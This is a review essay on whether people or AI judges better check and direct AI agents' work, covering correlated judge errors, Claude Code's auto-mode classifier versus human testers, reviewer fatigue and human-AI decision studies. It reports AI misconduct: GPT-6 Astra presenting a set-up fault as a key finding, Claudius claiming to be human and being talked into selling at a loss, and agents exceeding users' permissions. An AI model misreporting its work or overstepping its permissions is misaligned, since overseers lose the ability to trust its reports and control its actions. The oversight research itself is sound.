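Having a person judge the result does not solve this problem, because people, too, can tell only some cases apart. For example, no one can prove that a company's ten-year plan is good, its outcome won't be known for a decade, and few people have made enough such plans to show that they can judge them. An executive could authorize the plan, but her approval would be little evidence that it is good.

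### Meeting the specification and wanting the right thing

Even a perfectly reliable check can pass the wrong result. Suppose a British customer reports that the export button produces no file. The specification for the fix requires that clicking "Export" download every invoice from the selected calendar year. The agent writes a fix, the tests pass, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets the specification for any possible set of invoices. But the customer wanted the file for her tax return, and the British tax year starts on 6 April, so the file doesn't cover the period she needs. More checking against the specification would not reveal this, because the mistake is in the specification.

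She would see the problem as soon as she opened the file, although she had never thought to mention tax years. Catalini and colleagues call this the specification–verification asymmetry. People can often recognise a good result even when a full description of it would be impractical to write, so automation can be safe without that description. Together with Liang's observation that people discover some of their preferences by seeing them violated, this is probably the best theoretical reason to have a person judge the result. Her judgment both tests whether the agent followed her directions and supplies some of the direction that was missing.

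This reason applies to the customer but much less to an engineer who approves the fix on her behalf, because he may not know what the file is for. An AI judge that had read her earlier emails to the company might judge the result better than he would.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) explains why the emails would matter, using the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's account of what any regulator needs. A judge has to get its goals from outside, and it can tell two cases apart only if it receives different information about them. A judge that sees only the finished file cannot know that the dates are wrong. But more information may not be enough. In tests on simulated customer service, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that showing the policy document to a weaker AI judge changed nothing, while a stronger judge became stricter but no better at telling good work from bad.

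### When two checkers make the same mistake

Firms often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 fixes, of which 100 are bad. Each of two AI judges misses 20% of the bad fixes and approves all the good ones, and a fix ships only if both approve it. If q is the chance that one judge misses a bad fix and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss it is

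q² + ρq(1 − q).

| Errors of the two judges | Chance that both miss a bad fix | Bad fixes shipped | Bad share of what ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.56) | 13% | 13 | 1.4% |
| Fully shared (ρ = 1) | 20% | 20 | 2.2% |

One judge alone would also let 20 through, so a second judge that makes exactly the same errors catches nothing more. The middle row uses the average correlation that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured among three leading models from different companies.

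The calculation also qualifies what Catalini and colleagues say about using AI to verify AI. They multiply the rate at which agents drift from human intentions by a correlation penalty, κ_corr, which they assume to be much greater than 1. Yet the second judge in the table is at worst useless, since two judges let through no more bad fixes than one would. The harm comes if the company treats the two approvals as independent. It will then believe that 0.4% of its released fixes are bad when the true figure may be 2.2%, and it may release more fixes or dismiss the engineer who was catching some of the bad ones.

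A judge can share errors with other judges, but sharing them with the agent is worse. The 20% in the example is the judge's miss rate on this particular agent's mistakes. A judge that misses only 5% of faults in general may miss nearly all the faults that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent. If it shared the misunderstanding behind every one of the 100 bad fixes, all of them would ship.

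Models could share errors because they learn from much the same text and receive the same ambiguous request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places. It lists shared training, literal reading and unstated conventions as possible causes but could not separate them. It also lists disagreement among the human raters, in which case some of the apparent machine errors may be faults in the answer key. It is unclear how much using models from different developers would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors within a developer's models than between developers, whereas *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found about as much between providers as within them. Repeating the work does not help if every attempt contains the same mistake, and *VeriHarness* (2026) found cases in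 which an AI challenger upheld an error that all ten attempts shared.

This means people could have a role even if they are not better judges than machines. If an engineer replaced the second AI judge and missed 40% of the bad fixes, twice as many as that judge, but her errors were independent of the first judge's, only 8 bad fixes would ship. With two AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, 13 would ship. The engineer would do better than the second AI judge as long as she missed fewer than about 65% of the bad fixes. However, she loses some of that independence if she works from the same faulty specification, or if automation bias leads her to skim the fixes that the first judge has approved. Where someone can write an automated test that runs the code, the test could be just as independent and much cheaper.

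### Human judges as stand-ins

Much of this theory assumes that the human verdict is correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which also corrects AI judges with a small set of human labels, treats those labels as the truth. However, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes that human labels are not ground truth in general. Reviewers get tired, disagree with one another and miss faults. If the 400 labels in the earlier sample are systematically wrong, the estimate for all 10,000 fixes will be wrong too, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

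The usual argument for human judges is that the results are for people. But an engineer who approves an export file for customers to use is predicting what they would accept, and an AI judge that has learned from her past decisions is predicting what she would accept. Which of them better predicts the customers' verdicts is an empirical question, and sharing their humanity doesn't guarantee the engineer an advantage. She may still have a better claim to decide, because customers can complain to her and the company can hold her accountable.

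Even the customer can settle only some questions about the file. She knows better than the engineer or the AI judge which twelve months she wanted it to cover, but all three could miss a wrong invoice total.

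## Experiments on whether machines can choose what to work on

Most experiments on whether a machine can choose good tasks from a broad goal concern research ideas, usually for research on AI itself. This is because the ability is easiest to test where people already have a routine for rating proposals, as academics do in peer review. In a few other experiments, a model ran a small business and was scored on profit.

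### Blind ratings of research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals from 49 natural language processing researchers with proposals from an AI agent. Each researcher had ten days to write one proposal for $300. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, it retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

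The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to put down to chance. Overall scores were nearly level, at 4.85 and 4.68. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that could easily be chance. Si also picked 49 of the agent's ideas by hand, only 17 of which were among the agent's own top choices. These 49 scored 5.34 overall, slightly more than the 4.85 for the agent's choices, which suggests that the agent had generated better ideas than the ones it selected.

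The researchers' ideas were probably weaker than they could have been. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct, so asking it for more mostly produced repeats.

Si and colleagues chose the seven topics themselves, among them bias, coding and factuality, and matched them between the two sides. They did this because a model choosing its own topics might have picked safer ones, and reviewers would then have been scoring the topics as well as the ideas. This made the comparison of proposals fairer, but it also removed from the experiment much of what the head of a laboratory decides.

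### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

A proposal can sound exciting and then fail when somebody tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested for this by having 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results blind.

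| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse, because if each idea counts once, however many reviewers scored it, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance on every measure.

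Some of the 1.9-point drop may have nothing to do with the experiments. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. If lenient reviewers had raised some of those scores, new reviewers would probably have given lower ones. That might account for half a point of the drop, but hardly all of it.

The follow-up also showed that the scores experts gave ideas before execution were mostly a weak guide to the scores afterwards. For the excitement of AI ideas, the correlation was negative. An experienced researcher's choice between proposals may therefore not add much information.

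Few people are likely to repeat this experiment for every new model. Pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, came to about $2,660 per idea, or roughly $114,000 for all 43, before computing costs and reviewers' fees. Ratings of untested ideas are much cheaper. The newsletter Rift Dispatch reported in 2026 that scientists preferred research hypotheses from Anthropic's Mythos 5 in about 80% of blind comparisons. Mythos 5 is far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores in the table are out of date as a measure of what machines can propose. But the scientists were rating untested hypotheses, and ratings of that kind fell sharply in the follow-up. If the rival hypotheses came from an older model, the 80% would also measure progress between models rather than a lead over scientists.

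### Predicting which ideas will work

Researchers use "research taste" to mean a good sense of which ideas are worth the effort. Even a little is valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas, exactly one idea in each pair works, and the laboratory can try only one from each. Guessing yields 50 successes on average, and choosing correctly 60% of the time yields 60.

The 2024 study gives a low human baseline for taste. Si and colleagues took the ideas that some reviewers had put in the top and bottom quarters, and found that other reviewers sorted them the same way only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of five AI evaluators, a Claude model, reached 53.3%. The same model had scored 71.4% at picking the accepted paper from pairs of real conference submissions rewritten as proposals. But a proposal reconstructed from a finished paper may carry traces of how the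 experiments turned out, and the model might have been trained on some of the papers.

Later studies had models predict results instead of reviewers' opinions, which are a poor target if reviewers cannot foresee the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model receives two ideas and a set of standard tests, called benchmarks, and predicts which idea will score better on them. The hypothesis was that models could learn to do this better than human experts because they can absorb far more papers and results. Yet without additional training, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of early 2025, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that fetched relevant papers.

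Training models on past outcomes seems to help a good deal. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards to determine which idea won each comparison. Small models trained on these comparisons matched or beat frontier models. The paper proposes using such a model to shortlist ideas for AI agents, but acknowledges that it has too few experiments to measure how well that would work. Its data cover only natural language processing.

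*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and four universities, tested something close to that use. It drew on records of more than 2,600 past experiments, which had used over 171,000 hours on H100 chips, in nine research environments covering how developers train and run models. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments improved a model's ranking of untried changes in the same environment by 0.27 on Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is correct and about 0 when it is no better than random. The models then helped choose experiments over several rounds, up to a fixed limit. Knowledge from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other environments raised it by 11.6%.

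Across 13 models, adding this knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer. Taste of this kind seems closer to an employee's memory of what the firm has already tried than to general intelligence. Catalini and colleagues would count such memory as a firm's private knowledge. This taste should therefore be strongest where an organisation keeps good records and weakest in a new field. Neither of the two gains is measured against an experienced researcher.

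All three studies also define success as a higher score on a measure that people chose. A model could become excellent at predicting benchmark results without being able to tell which benchmarks are worth improving. Some evidence suggests that models neglect this side of research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than expert reviewers did.

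### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Choosing an idea is only the first of many decisions in a research project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on longer stretches of its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, which covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric, a list of requirements that set out the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

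In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models, again graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

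A model can average 82% and still almost never finish a job. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real requirements are not independent and some matter more than others. The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks as models master them makes it more likely that no model will pass any of the remaining ones.

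In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In the October round, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. During one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would have suspected the set-up, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

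This kind of direction happens in the middle of the work, when someone has to notice that the question has changed or that the first answer is not worth pursuing. Every's sandwich has no obvious place for such decisions. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to choose between its own plan and a colleague's might not correct a bad first attempt.

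Epoch was judging work that its own staff do, and its standard is partly a matter of house style. A cluttered graph from Fable 5.1 failed partly because Epoch's designers make clean ones. Another organisation might have accepted more of the output, but it would be less likely to accept research that mistook a faulty setting for a discovery.

### Shops run by AI agents

A business's profit or loss is a more objective score than a reviewer's judgment. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described how Claude Sonnet 3.7 had run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model owned a vending machine and was to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The model could search the web,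 keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and set prices.

The shop lost money. Employees persuaded the model, which Anthropic had named Claudius, to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a time, the model also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported results for newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and for additional machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic had also changed the set-up, for example by adding software for keeping track of customers, so the improvement cannot be credited to better models alone. The news site The Decoder noted that the agent was still open to manipulation, made legal errors and tended to be too friendly without strict guidelines.

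Few of those remaining faults are failures to find a good product. A shopkeeper who knows that the shop should make a profit but sells at a loss because a customer asks nicely has stopped pursuing a goal that somebody else supplied. A model might choose products well and still need a person to stop it from giving them away.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes giving a model a wider choice of what to work on. The newsletter's author told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the author's time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

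Choosing a business from everything one could sell is much closer to what a founder does than choosing snacks for a vending machine. However, the model came out in November 2026, so the year has barely begun, and the experience of Si and colleagues is a reason to wait for the results. The experiment is also a single case, with no human founder working from the same instruction.

### Goals that people had already set

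In all of these tests, people fixed the goal before the machine chose anything.

| Test | What people fixed | What the machine chose |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Seven topics and a template | The research proposal |
| *Language Models as AI Research World Models* | The environment and the measure of gain | Which experiments looked most promising |
| Hong | The tasks and the standard | How to do them, including some research directions |
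| Anthropic | A vending machine that should make a profit | Products and prices |
| One Useful Thing | An income and a limit on the owner's time | The business itself |

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, is like the shop in that agents choose products and prices as a means of making money. Users who reject an agent's plan are also judging a means to something they asked for. An AI system that proves a famous conjecture is answering a question that mathematicians posed.

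The gap is hard to close, because an experimenter needs a measure of success to score a choice, and that measure is already a goal. If Claudius had decided that the shop's real purpose was to cheer people up and had given the snacks away, Anthropic's accounts would have shown a loss. Anthropic could instead have asked its employees whether they liked the new purpose. But that would have tested whether the model could guess what the employees wanted, which is again a goal that came from people.

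These experiments therefore cannot settle whether Shipper is right that people must be the source of a system's ultimate goals. They can show how broad an instruction a machine can work from, and the instructions have broadened from asking for a proposal on a set topic to asking for a business of any kind. Success with a narrow instruction is weak evidence of success with a broader one. For example, a model that ranks experiments well within one environment may be unable to judge when to abandon that environment.

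Failures are hard to interpret too, because most of the tests require the agent to both choose the work and do it. If an agent's business fails, the idea may have been bad, or the idea may have been good and the agent's sales emails poor. The 2025 follow-up avoided this problem by having human researchers carry out both sets of ideas, so it tests direction better than most later work does, even though its model is obsolete.

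The accounting company could borrow the design by randomly assigning each month to a product manager or an agent, who would choose which bugs to fix. The same pipeline would make the fixes throughout, and the company would compare complaints and cancelled subscriptions between the two sets of months. The trial would have to be long, because customers may take months to leave and the effects of one chooser's decisions could show up in the other's months. It would still test whether a machine can find the work that matters when nobody has handed it a task, a question existing experiments mostly leave out.

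## Experiments on whether people or machines check better

Checking is easier to test than choosing what to work on, because an experimenter can plant a fault and count how many people find it. Researchers have done this with programmers, radiologists and people with no technical background, but few of these experiments also tested a machine on the same faults.

### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

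By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an AI classifier blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this classifier with people.

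A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and two of the overlap figures, and the other two follow by subtraction.

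| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone and 76 points more than the testers alone.

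The testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed if their errors had been independent of the machine's. That would have raised the joint rate to 90.5%. They blocked only 6, so they did worse than usual on the commands the machine missed. But independence would have added only one point to the joint rate, and the main problem is that the testers caught so few commands overall. A reviewer who caught 60% of the commands, independently of the machine, would have raised the joint rate to 95.6%. A second classifier as good as the first would have raised it to about 93%, if the two had the error correlation of 0.56 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured for AI judges on a different task.

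Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

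Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits commercially from longer uninterrupted sessions. The testers also risked nothing, because the code wasn't theirs. Some evidence from real projects also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

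A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering report, gives both error rates. The version it describes blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, usually because it treated a vague instruction as consent. The report calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

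All of this concerns permission for single actions. A bug fix made entirely of harmless commands can still export the wrong twelve months of invoices, and none of those commands would trigger a block in auto mode.

### Rejected commands and rejected plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. This fits the idea that people are more useful near the start of a job. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, while it is still easy to change.

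The contrast does not show that they change it for the better. If 3% of commands and 39% of plans were bad, perfect reviewers would still produce these figures. A user may also reject a sound plan because seeing it made her want something else. To test whether people direct the agent well at this point, someone would have to carry out both the rejected plans and their replacements and compare the results, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas.

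The figures suggest that a company should be careful about what it asks people to approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that a reviewer has a fixed amount of attention, and concludes that a system that escalates 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that escalates five. That conclusion comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing reviewers. The paper also measures how far reviewers agreed about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some approvals that look careless may therefore be honest differences of opinion, though probably not many in Anthropic's experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous.

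### Better conditions for human reviewers

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled email, a trip and some shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the task required. Participants who approved or denied each action separately blocked 59.6% of these unnecessary actions.

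The conditions in Yan's study favoured the participants, because each prompt described the action in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. In programming, by contrast, people may approve dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. Some of the approvals in the study were probably deliberate rather than oversights. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted it to.

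For another group, a model screened the actions first and sent ten of them to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped the seven, but also three necessary actions. The approvals were errors by the limits of the assigned task, but not necessarily by what the participant wanted, since a person who wants a lounge pass is entitled to buy one.

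*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people judge finished work, which is a different job from approving an action. In the study, 36 programmers each used a coding agent to write six small Python functions. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks missed. Participants were warned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

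Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor safeguard. The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, although they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. Advanced programmers also did better than beginners, resolving 57% of the defects compared with 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

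A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When the defective task immediately followed one where the checks had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers will be least alert when the pipeline has been working well.

The checks caught none of the 71 defects, because the researchers had chosen defects that the checks would miss. The 39% therefore adds to what automated testing catches, but we can't tell from it whether people are better than an AI judge that reads the same code. Better displays may not raise the figure much. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and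 felt more confident, but they were not noticeably more accurate.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial verification tasks. An engineer who will have to repair a bad release may read more carefully than a paid participant, but may also have dozens of other changes to read that day.

### When the machine advises and the person decides

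Anthropic's comparison calculates the joint figure as if either the tester or the machine could block a command, so adding a person cannot lower the detection rate. In many workplaces, however, the machine makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, so the person can overrule the machine when it is right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, and the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (both differences are Hedges' g).

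Combining people with AI improved performance when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and worsened it when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

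These experiments suggest that people can tell when to trust an AI system if they are good at the task themselves, but not if they are bad at it. If so, having a person make the final judgment will tend to help less as the systems improve, and can eventually make the results worse.

The AI systems in that review are old, and most were not generative. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. They used AI agents to find the experiments and extract the results. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI on its own, and the rest can't show whether adding a person improved on it. The update is also limited to peer-reviewed papers, which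 delays evidence about the newest models, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This offers some support for the sandwich, which also divides the work, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the division caused the improvement.

In a well-known example from medicine, physicians working with an AI system did worse than the system alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but giving physicians access to the model did not make them use its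 answers.

People can also trust a machine too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Reader's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
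|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These rates imply that, with 30% of the suggestions wrong, an inexperienced reader would get about 62% of the mammograms right and a very experienced reader about 71%. Copying every suggestion would get 70% right, so even expert checking would add only about one point. The AI product did not exist, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice. In practice, they would probably stop trusting a tool that was wrong this often.

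Studies with other health workers found a similar effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made 223 professionals less accurate than they were without advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians followed a language model's mistakes. Explanations from the AI don't reliably solve this problem. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations too.

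A reviewer can keep her judgment independent by recording her own verdict before she sees the machine's, but she then has to do the whole evaluation herself.

### How accurate AI judges are

AI judges agree with people much more often on some kinds of work than on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took 5,003 existing human judgments from nine datasets and gave the same cases to three low-priced language models. On yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies, the models matched the human verdict 70 to 80% of the time. On learners' essays, where they had to choose the exact level on a scale, they matched it only 14 to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the other raters' average 51% of the time.

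For long answers to everyday questions, the three models matched the human label 65 to 72% of the time, while individual raters matched it only 55% of the time. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%. High agreement can therefore result from a shortcut, so a company that tests an AI judge should also test a crude rule on the same cases.

The most expensive of these three judges cost only about $20 for all 5,003 verdicts. More capable models do better on some tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93% accurate at picking the better of two answers on a general benchmark, but they averaged 71% on a set of questions about safety.

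Their remaining errors overlap heavily. On the general benchmark the three models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With each judge wrong on 8% of cases, two independent judges would both be wrong on fewer than 1 case in 100, and 7.7 times that is about 5 in 100. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 1.4.

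Choosing more accurate models does not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that their errors overlap more. Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the general benchmark, the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Independent judges help little if they are often wrong, which was also the problem with Anthropic's testers.

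Escalating doubtful cases from a cheap judge to a better one has the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tried this with Jev, a classifier that answers rubric questions without writing any text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to them saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable threshold.

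AI judges can also favour their own work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites 2023 research that found this bias, along with preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. Hong's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests that self-preference persists. A company can avoid its most direct form by having one model write the code and another judge it.

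### Tests and maintainers

Automatic checks of software usually consist of tests. An open-source project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a broader standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the two. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes for real bugs by running tests. They did so without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each change.

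METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness or inconsistency, METR divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% counted as 50%. The adjusted rates still averaged 24 points below the models' test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have entered the project.

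Some of the rejected changes were plainly wrong because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Almost all the tests' errors were in passing bad changes rather than failing good ones. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, they found a valid change for only one bug. A company could therefore use such tests to reject bad work automatically and have its reviewers check only what passes.

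The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise. METR does not take the result as a limit on what agents can do. The fixes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the accepted human versions.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgment into criteria that a machine can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down what would make them accept or refuse a change to their own projects. Tests check some of the criteria and a language model checks others.

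One task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The screen shows the same text either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file. The model's code fails the maintainer's criteria for this reason.

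Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the harder version of the benchmark, gives zero to any change a maintainer would block. The best model at its October launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Lu and colleagues state that the original benchmark misclassifies 81% fewer solutions than a rival, SWE-Bench Pro. This figure comes from the benchmark's developer and doesn't measure how often maintainers agree with the automatic verdict.

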